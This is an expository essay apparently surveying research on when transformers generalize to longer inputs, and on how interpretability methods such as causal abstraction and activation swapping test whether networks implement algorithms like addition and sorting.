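In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalize to longer inputs on a task if a short program can solve it in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Xinting Huang and colleagues later proved a version of the conjecture for a related language, C-RASP, under an idealized model of training. A C-RASP program can count how often something has occurred so far and compare the counts.

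Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a C-RASP program that checks whether brackets are balanced when they are nested up to four deep. It requires two things:

- At every point, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets is between 0 and 4.
- At the end, the two numbers are equal.

The program classifies such strings correctly at any length, but it rejects a balanced string nested five deep. A procedure can therefore be general along one dimension, such as length, but not along another, such as depth, so anyone who claims that a network has learned a general procedure should say which dimension they mean.

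Experiments have mostly supported the conjecture. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) reports that models tend to generalize on tasks that have C-RASP programs and fail on tasks that don't. Model size has predicted generalization less well. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters all failed to add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers, however, could add 60-digit ones.

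A fact about the task's procedure predicts success, which seems to favor the algorithmic account, but interpolation may also explain the result. The bracket program uses only the difference between two counts. This difference takes five values in valid strings, and all five appear in short strings, so by this measure short strings already cover long ones.

Writing out intermediate steps does not remove the limits on length. A transformer that does so can in principle carry out any computation, but Kraus and colleagues prove that, with standard position encodings and a fixed set of symbols, the C-RASP guarantee extends only to problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Two obstacles are copying long strings and finding the latest value of a variable that has changed several times. If the written steps list each change rather than only the new value, the network can find the latest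 value by comparing counts instead of locating the last entry. For example, a variable that started at 0 and has changed "from 0 to 1" three times and "from 1 to 0" twice must now be 1.

Kraus and colleagues prove that their idealized learner can generalize to longer inputs on any computation, given an unlimited supply of unique labels and steps written in this way. In their experiments, labels and recorded changes also improved length generalization on hard tasks such as tracking the order of shuffled objects. The format in which a network writes its steps can therefore affect whether it extends a procedure to longer inputs.

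### How long training inputs have to be

Even a perfect learner may need long training inputs to find the right procedure. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) consider a learner that sees the correct answer for every string up to some length and picks the simplest hypothesis that fits. They ask how large that length must be for the learner to be right on strings of every length.

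If two finite automata have at most n states each and agree on every string of length up to 2n − 2, they agree on all strings. An automaton for parity needs two states, "odd so far" and "even so far", so testing strings of up to two symbols is enough. There are seven of these, including the empty string, and any automaton with at most two states that gets all seven right computes parity. The bound on the number of states rules out alternatives like quus.

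For many other kinds of procedure, nobody can calculate such a length. Chen and colleagues show this for context-free grammars, which can describe brackets nested to any depth. They did find bounds for C-RASP programs with one layer of counting. Yang and colleagues then proved that there is no computable bound for C-RASP programs in general, even with two layers. Their proof relies on a result from 1970 that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. In outline, it goes as follows:

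1. For any such equation, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the numbers of its different letters solve the equation.
2. The program therefore accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution, and otherwise rejects everything.
3. If one could calculate how long the strings have to be to distinguish this program from one that rejects everything, one could test all strings up to that length and find out whether the equation has a solution.
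4. Since no algorithm can do this for every equation, no such calculation exists.

The result carries over to two-layer transformers if the calculations inside attention become more precise as the input gets longer. For transformers with fixed precision throughout, Yang and colleagues found a bound, but it grows exponentially with the size of the network. For instance, a network with p bits of precision can be built to accept only strings with at least 2^p a's. For p = 20, it rejects every string with fewer than 1,048,576 a's, so on all shorter strings it behaves exactly like a network that rejects everything.

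A finite test can therefore prove that a network works on inputs of every length only if something limits how complicated the network's mechanism could be, and even then the tests needed may be far too long to run.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the need for very long training strings may help explain why length generalization in experiments is always partial, for example from 50 symbols to 150 or from 40 to 500. But their theorems concern the worst case, and parity, for example, needs only seven examples, so a particular network may fail on longer inputs for a more ordinary reason.

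### Two ways to sort 16 numbers

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026, *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*) found such a reason in small networks that sort. They trained two-layer transformers without position encodings to sort 16 different whole numbers between 1 and 256 in increasing order. The networks received the same training data and differed only in their random starting parameters. All learned to sort 16 numbers perfectly.

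The researchers then switched off the second attention layer. Some networks, which Gatmiry and colleagues call single-stage, still sorted perfectly, while others, which they call two-stage, got almost no list right. Only the two-stage networks sorted longer lists almost perfectly, up to a list of all 256 numbers.

To sort a list, a network has to find the next larger number after each number it writes. In a single-stage network, the first attention layer picks out several candidates, and later parts of the network seem to choose among them. In a two-stage network, the first layer appears to give the second an upper limit, so the second only has to search between the current number and that limit. The first layer contributes more when the next number is close, and the second contributes more when it is far away. On lists eight times as long as in training, the first layer of single-stage networks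 gave substantial attention to 8.7 numbers on average, compared with 3.1 for two-stage networks.

Single-stage networks fail on some lists of 16 numbers, as well as on longer lists. They cannot sort 16 consecutive numbers in random order, such as those from 101 to 116. Such lists hardly ever occur in training, because 16 random numbers are usually well spread out. Longer lists drawn from the same 256 numbers are more crowded, which may explain some of the failures on them. The results on longer lists are therefore not enough to conclude that the two-stage networks learned to sort and the single-stage networks only learned to handle lists like those in training.

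| Numbers in the list | Average gap between neighbors after sorting | Share of gaps equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

The networks therefore failed on longer lists partly because their training data included few closely spaced numbers, which are common when lists are long.

Results from changing the length of the training lists support this explanation. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 numbers scored 89% on fully consecutive lists, and those trained on lists of 64 scored 100%. But large gaps are rarer in longer lists, and the networks trained on longer lists handled large gaps worse. Every network, including the two-stage ones, handled gaps up to a certain size and failed abruptly beyond it. That limit was lower when the average gap in training was smaller. So although the two-stage networks passed the length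 test, they had not learned to sort every list of numbers between 1 and 256.

The two kinds of network trained on the same examples, so coverage cannot explain the difference between them. It came from their starting parameters. In a version with numbers up to 128, 26% of networks became two-stage when both layers started at a scale of 0.01. All of them did when the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead. When each layer had two attention heads, which attend to the input separately, even single-stage networks sorted longer lists, so using the second layer was not essential for sorting them.

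The pattern reversed when the task was to find the smallest number in a list, with the single-stage networks doing better on longer lists. The two-stage networks made more errors when many numbers were close to the smallest, which again becomes more common as lists grow. The single-stage networks had more trouble with repeated numbers. In both tasks, the networks that did better on longer lists were those whose difficult inputs did not become more common with length. One therefore can't use the number of layers a network uses or the simplicity of its solution to predict which network will do better on longer lists.

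### What a failure can mean

Like a ten-digit calculator, a network that fails on longer inputs may have a procedure that works only within certain limits. One such limit is how sharply attention can distinguish between numbers. Suppose a network looking for the smallest number gives it the score a and gives each of n copies of the second-smallest number the score b. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so the smallest number gets more weight than all the copies together only if

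a − b > ln n.

If the difference between the scores is 5, the network works with 148 copies but fails with 149, though it runs the same procedure in both cases. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that this may be why repeated numbers are hard.

The structure of a task can also limit how well a network generalizes to longer inputs. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that follow a chain of instructions and write down each intermediate state. In one kind of task, the instructions are like turns of a dial, where exactly one turn leads from any position to any other. In another, they are like shuffles of five cards, and the network has to track one card. Of the 120 possible shuffles, 24 move a card from one given position to another.

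Huang and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can learn both tasks from short chains. It then generalizes to much longer chains on dial-like tasks, but only to a fixed multiple of the training length on shuffles. The rule for applying a shuffle does not change with length, but finding the right shuffle gets harder because other instructions in the chain draw some attention away from the relevant one. The researchers extended the range by training the network on its own written solutions to chains twice as long, then doubling the length again and repeating the process.

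Small errors can also accumulate. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a solver gets each move right 99.9% of the time and cannot recover from errors, it solves the puzzle about 88% of the time with 7 disks (127 moves), but only about 2% of the time with 12 disks (4,095 moves). This looks like a sudden collapse when the success rate is plotted against the number of disks, even though the solver is equally reliable on each move.

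Accumulated errors probably don't explain why accuracy collapsed beyond the trained lengths in Barman and colleagues' addition tests. Addition takes one step per column, so a 1% error rate per column would lower accuracy only from about 90% for ten digits to 82% for twenty. Barman and colleagues also tried six remedies from earlier research, and some considerably extended the range but did not remove the collapse. These results make it more plausible that the models lacked a general procedure, but problems with representing positions could also cause the collapse.

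Researchers can look for the source of a failure by separating the parts of the task. *LEAD* (2026) gives a model the optimal strategy for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, then records wrong moves separately from mistakes in updating the disks' positions. Researchers can also give a model repeated attempts at the same problem. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a small model, R1-7B, solved none of a set of four-digit base-7 multiplications on its first attempt, but solved 26% of them within 32 attempts. Such products can have millions of possible values, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the successes. The model probably had a method that it seldom carried out without error.

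### Frontier models with and without tools

Large language models also struggle with long problems when they work without tools. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested several models on arithmetic. Frontier models were right more than half the time on multiplications of up to eight digits, but every model failed at 15 digits. Long additions, which take far fewer steps, remained manageable. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers by the school method takes 225 digit-by-digit products, while adding them takes 15 column sums. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar collapse on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi in tests of models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

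Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. They gave models some of the terms of a randomly generated logical formula, along with 32 examples of inputs and their outputs, and asked for the next term. Each term combines an on-off switch with three of 12 variables, and the formula outputs 1 when an odd number of its terms are true. The model has to cancel the effect of the known terms in each example, then work out which three variables explain what remains. The procedure is the same however many terms are known, but with 255 known terms it involves checking up to 8,160 term-example pairs.

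The table shows how often two frontier models found the right term among the 220 possibilities. Newer models have since replaced both. The results with tools include only completed responses.

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, with tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
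| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

The tool let the models run code. They could evidently write the correct procedure as a program, so their failures without tools do not show that they lacked the procedure. They failed when they had to carry out all the steps themselves. Koplow and colleagues also let two smaller models solve one step with code, then asked them for the next term without letting them run code. The working program was still in their context, but their accuracy was at most 0.4%, about the same as guessing.

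Success with tools does not settle which account is right either. Once a model has written a short program, the length of the problem hardly matters, because the program handles 255 terms as well as 15. The success doesn't show how the model came up with the program. It may have reasoned it out, or it may have adapted similar programs from its training data, which would fit the coverage account.

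Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found a comparable benefit from tools. Twelve mostly older models had to find moves that would turn one arrangement of objects into another. Without tools, their accuracy fell below 50% once the shortest solution took between 19 and 31 moves, depending on the model. Overall, they solved 17–42% of the puzzles without tools and 76–94% with them. Guo and colleagues think that each step becomes less reliable as the written reasoning grows. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right 78% of the time at 10 moves and 34% at 30, whereas a constant error rate per move would give about 47% at 30. But the models had to find the moves as well as carry them out, and part of the decline may be because longer puzzles require more searching.

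Tools help most when a problem is long enough for the model's own errors to add up. In tests of three open models, *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* found that simple tool calls raised accuracy on arithmetic expressions with 30 operators by 18 to 35 percentage points. On short expressions, they sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, because each call could introduce a mistake. Long chains of calls are possible if each call is reliable enough. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a language model using 196 dependent tool calls to carry out MD5, a standard method for computing a file's digital fingerprint. To finish such a chain nine times out of ten, the model must get each call right about 99.95% of the time.

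Tools do not prevent a decline when each step is a new problem. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), models with coding tools repeatedly extended their own programs. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested, the share of runs that had passed every step so far fell from 54.7% in the first fifth of a task to 19.2% in the last fifth. The number of steps is not a structural dimension here, because no single procedure solves them all. The decline is therefore some evidence about the models' reliability, but little evidence about whether they have learned procedures.

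### What a success can mean

Success on longer inputs does not show that a network has a general procedure, because the inputs may be familiar in ways unrelated to length. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes an extreme case, a 321-parameter model that makes no errors when multiplying numbers 683 times as long as those in training. When people write numbers in a row, a digit of the product can depend on digits far away, but this model receives the digits on a grid arranged so that each step involves only neighboring cells.

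On the grid, a long multiplication consists of many small neighborhoods of cells, most or all of which can also occur in short multiplications. The test problems as a whole are very far from the training data, but training may have covered every neighborhood in them. The model runs a procedure that works at every tested length, and one can also say that it succeeds because it has seen every local situation before. The collapse argument therefore also applies to a network that passes an extreme length test.

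A model can also succeed because of regularities in the test problems. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a language model on addition problems of up to six digits. Accuracy generally fell as the numbers got longer, but it did not fall steadily as carries crossed more columns. The three versions scored between 96.8% and 100% on problems where a carry crossed every column, but only between 65.6% and 73.8% on problems whose digits suggested a long carry that did not occur.

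A network that looked only a few columns to the right for carries would have failed on long carries. These models had the opposite problem, and may have picked up on digit patterns that usually go with long carries. Testing them only on long carries would have shown almost perfect accuracy on what looks like the hardest kind of addition. The misleading problems had no more digits than the others, so adding digits would not have been the most direct way to find the weakness. Keeping the length fixed and breaking the usual link between the digit pattern and the carry revealed more, just as the lists of 16 consecutive numbers exposed the single-stage sorting networks without being any longer.

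## Evidence from inside the network

Researchers first told the two kinds of sorting network apart by switching off a layer, and the consecutive lists then confirmed the difference. In a causal intervention like this, researchers change something inside a network and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Interventions can show which steps a network carries out, which often can't be determined from its answers alone. But researchers have to decide which activations represent which step, and this choice can determine the result.

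### Swapping an intermediate result

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone proposes that it first computes s = a + b and then adds c. One way to check is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts s from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain s, but later layers might not use it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that networks can encode properties of language that their task doesn't require.

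A better test is to change s. Researchers run the network on 1, 2 and 3, then on 4, 5 and 7. They take the activations that supposedly hold s in the second run, copy them into the first, and let the first run finish. The output shows what the copied activations held.

| What the copied activations hold | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| The whole sum | 16 |
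| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

An output of 12 is strong evidence for the proposal because it is the wrong answer to both problems. Deleting the activations would be weaker evidence, because it would probably ruin the answer whether they held s or c. Later parts of a network can also partly compensate for a deletion, so a component may matter more than its removal suggests. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does.

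### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the formal version of this test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a map between them under which changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe how researchers usually check this:

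1. They choose a layer and a reversible function φ that turns its activations h into a new set of coordinates, φ(h).
2. They assign separate coordinates to each variable of the algorithm.
3. They run the network on two inputs, copy the coordinates for one variable from the second run into the first, and use φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations.
4. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs.

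The share of swaps on which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The function φ is necessary because a variable may be spread over several neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations h₁ = 2s − c and h₂ = 2c − s, and the network outputs h₁ + h₂, which equals s + c. Neither activation equals s, but (2h₁ + h₂)/3 does. For the input 1, 2 and 3, both activations are 3. Changing s to 9 while keeping c at 3 makes them 15 and −3, and the output becomes 12, as the algorithm requires. Here φ is linear, meaning it only multiplies activations by fixed numbers and adds the results. Researchers usually restrict φ to linear functions and train it to make the swaps succeed.

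### Neurons that respond to simple patterns

Arithmetic is the most studied case in language models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether models learn an algorithm for arithmetic or memorize answers. They studied four models that are now old, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. Llama3-8B reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it does not receive the digits separately.

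The researchers first replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. This identified a circuit, a small set of components that accounted for 96% of the model's performance by their measure. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where later layers worked out the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to do this.

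Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when, for example, one of the numbers in the problem was even or fell within a certain range. The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into such types, which they called heuristics. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy, from about 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the pattern, and usually affected other problems less.

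Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many unrelated rules that each add a little support for an answer. They distinguished this from memorization of whole problems, because each neuron responds to many problems, and from a robust algorithm, because the rules are unrelated and the model still makes mistakes. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics developed gradually during training and did not replace an earlier mechanism.

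### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a different account of the same task in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, where one full turn takes 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. Numbers with the same last digit are together on the 10-step circle. They call the combined shape of the line and circles a helix.

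To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, the researchers ran it on one sum and replaced the activations for the first number with a description of another number in terms of the line and circles. This raised the score of the answer for the new number by up to 7.2 points on average, compared with 8.3 for that number's real activations and 6.1 for a general-purpose summary of the same size. The description also worked for numbers they had not used to fit it, but not when they fitted it to the numbers in scrambled order.

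The proposed algorithm is the clock algorithm found in small networks trained on modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The evidence is weakest for the central step, in which the network combines the two numbers' helices. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how it does this, and suggest that it uses trigonometric identities. The helix for the sum explained less of the behavior of Llama3.1-8B than of GPT-J, and Llama3.1-8B may use additional methods.

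Another study in 2025 traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95. The last-digit pathway also helps the model predict dates in citations, where the model adds a journal's volume number to the year before the journal's first volume. When researchers replaced "6 + 9" with "9 + 9" inside the model, its prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. When asked to explain its addition, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school.

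These accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to even sums implements a heuristic, but it also gives the sum's position on a circle with a period of 2. The last-digit pathway similarly corresponds to a period of 10. The accounts differ mainly on whether the neurons form an organized whole.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle and could have found the answer by moving six steps around it.

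Experiments that copy the internal sum from one prompt to another support this. When the researchers copied the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". Copying in the other direction, from a question about months into an addition problem, produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases and never a month. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both lead to September.

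The model sometimes predicted sums that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. We would expect this error if the model located the sum only on circles. The researchers found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall at the same point on every circle.

Much of the addition took place in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons formed separate groups, one for each period. Two neurons, for example, responded to odd and even sums, and removing only these made the model more likely to choose a neighboring number of the wrong parity. Together, the neurons in a group compute the sum's position on a circle, although each neuron looks like a heuristic on its own.

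The model used the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, as one would expect from a procedure. Such a procedure also explains some of the model's mistakes. When the model got a months question wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying its internal result into an addition problem still gave the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the model apparently added correctly but failed to convert the result into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not trace how the conversion works, and they studied only one model.

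The circle of months is easy to find in the model's activations, but the model does not use it to add, so the shape of a representation is not enough to infer a procedure. *Convergent Evolution*, a 2026 paper on number representations, likewise finds that models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in how those representations function. In small models trained only on addition, whether circles appeared depended on how the model split numbers into tokens.

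### When a set of heuristics is an algorithm

A sufficiently complete set of heuristics can determine every answer. For sums from 0 to 999, ten rules could identify the last digit, and 100 rules could each identify a block of ten numbers, such as 150 to 159. Only 158 is in that block and ends in 8. If all 110 rules responded correctly, they would give the right answer to every problem, regardless of the order in which the network applied them. The two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku could work the same way, because the last digit determines the answer if the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum.

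Such a set of rules is an algorithm by Marr's definition, even if the rules have no fixed order. Mistakes don't rule this out either, since a person who knows column addition can forget to carry. But unlike column addition, the set needs more rules as the numbers grow. It needs 100 blocks for sums below 1,000 and would need a billion for ten-digit sums, so it is a general procedure only within the smaller range.

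The list of rules is also an incomplete explanation. A neuron can respond to sums between 150 and 159 only if the network has already added the numbers, at least roughly. The circles may explain part of that calculation, because a neuron can detect a pattern such as "ends in 8" from the sum's position on a circle.

Errors can help tell the mechanisms apart, but only if one looks at where they occur as well as how large they are.

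| Mechanism | Typical error on two-digit sums | Where it should occur |
|---|---|---|
| Column addition that sometimes misses a carry | 10 too low | Only where the last digits add up to 10 or more |
| Circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 | 10 too low or too high | Not only where there is a carry |
| Rough estimate plus last digit | 10 too low or too high | Where the estimate is poor |
| Memorized answers with gaps | No fixed size | Problems that were rare in training |

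When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark rejected missed carries, which would make an answer 10 too low, as the explanation for the low answers because these errors were not significantly more likely when the last digits required a carry.

The circles explain the pattern better. Suppose the network scores each possible answer by how closely it matches the sum on the four circles, with equal weight on each circle. The right answer scores 4. An answer that is off by 10 matches perfectly on three circles and scores 3.81, while an answer that is off by 1 scores only 1.12. A little noise is therefore much more likely to produce an error of 10 than an error of 1. The estimate and last-digit pathways would produce similar errors, so we can't tell from this pattern which of those two accounts is right.

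*The Shape of Addition* (2026) uses errors to infer carries inside models that write out their answers digit by digit. It treats a digit that is one too low as a lost carry, and a digit that is one too high as a carry the model added by mistake. This assumes that the model otherwise adds the digits correctly, which the paper checks separately. The GPT-J result shows why such a check matters.

Even the failures of heuristics can be hard to interpret. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to make mistakes on problems where few heuristics applied. But on average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to the ones it got right, though they gave the correct answer slightly less support.

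### Matching any network to any algorithm

Causal abstraction becomes much weaker evidence if φ can be any reversible function. Sutter and colleagues proved that one can then match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
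- The steps of the algorithm can be placed in the order of the network's layers.
- The network gives the right answers.

The three-number example shows roughly why. Suppose a network adds the numbers without ever computing s.

1. Each input produces its own pattern of activations, so φ can label that pattern with the values of s and c for that input.
2. A swap creates a new combination, such as s = 9 and c = 3, for which the algorithm's output is 12.
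3. Some pattern of activations makes the rest of the network output 12, so φ can assign that pattern to the new combination.

With such a φ, every swap succeeds, but only because φ contains the information about which activations give the required output. Success in the test is taken as evidence about the network, although it comes from the unrestricted map. The existence premise of the collapse argument has a similar problem, because what is attributed to interpolation comes from an unrestricted representation.

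This can also happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and then chooses one. With a complex φ, it perfectly matched untrained models with random parameters. It also largely matched small trained models that had never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

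### Several explanations for one network

Even with simple maps, several explanations can fit the same network. Suppose the activations in one layer are a, b and c, and the next layer adds all three at once, without first computing a + b or b + c. A linear map φ can use a + b, a − b and c as its coordinates. If the activations are 1, 2 and 3, changing a + b from 3 to 9 while keeping the other two coordinates the same turns them into 4, 5 and 3. The network then outputs 12, which is 9 + 3, just as it would if it had computed a + b first. It passes every test of this kind, and with other coordinates it also passes every test for having computed b + c first.

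One can rule out these explanations by checking whether a and b are still separately available in that layer. If they are, the network may not have added them yet. Feucht and colleagues found that before the layer with the 28 neurons, they could replace the starting month and the number of months separately, with over 95% success. Immediately after that layer, success at replacing the month fell by about 80 percentage points, while they could now replace the result almost perfectly. This suggests that the layer combined the month and the number.

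In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are true or false. The networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation, and in all cases more than one passed. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behavior, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could match the same network under causal tests, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network. Passing a test therefore does not show that an explanation is the only one that would pass.

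### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

Hilary Putnam had raised this problem in a 1988 book, where he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock passes through four slightly different physical states as it warms in the sun. If we define A as "the first or third state of the rock" and B as "the second or fourth", the rock goes through A, B, A and B, just as the program does. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it had the same structure as the program. He concluded that computation depends on how an observer describes a system.

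In a 1996 reply, David Chalmers argued that implementing a program requires more than going through the right sequence of states once. The system would also have to make the right transitions if it were in other states or received other inputs. Most programs also have states with several parts, like the variables s and c. Chalmers required each part to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the transitions to hold for every combination of values. A program with ten true-or-false variables has 1,024 combinations. A rock is extremely unlikely to satisfy all these conditions.

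The first requirement is not enough to defend causal abstraction, because swapping activations already tests what a network would do in other states, and Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted maps pass that test. The second requirement excludes those maps. An unrestricted φ can mix all the neurons in a layer, so its variables need not correspond to separate physical parts.

### Restricting the map

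The strictest rule requires each variable in an algorithm to have its own neurons. This rule could reject algorithms that a network actually runs, because networks often seem to spread one piece of information over many neurons and use the same neuron for several purposes.

Most researchers instead allow only linear maps, because they hypothesize that networks encode information linearly. Sutter and colleagues say that their triviality result does not apply under this restriction. In their experiment with names, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once a model had been fully trained, as they should if they test what the model has learned. But Sutter and colleagues cannot justify the restriction in principle, and they cite growing evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly. Linear maps also sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the network answered correctly,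 so part of the match may come from the maps rather than the network. Kantamneni and Tegmark regard their helix as evidence against the strongest version of the linear hypothesis, although a linear map can still pick out the plane in which a circle lies.

The map must also work on inputs unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues trained a complex map on sentences with some names, and it failed on sentences with other names, which suggests that it had memorized facts about particular names. Ordinary test data, which resemble the training data, are not strict enough, because their complex maps worked on such data. This requirement resembles the rule that researchers must choose a kernel before seeing the data.

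The addition mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B does fairly well by this standard. Feucht and colleagues located the circles using only ordinary addition problems, then used the circles to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. For example, setting the internal sum to 6 was meant to change the answer to "what is four months after March?" from "July" to "June". Such changes generally worked, but they had to make the inserted values ten times as strong as the originals, which suggests that the later layers also use something other than the circles.
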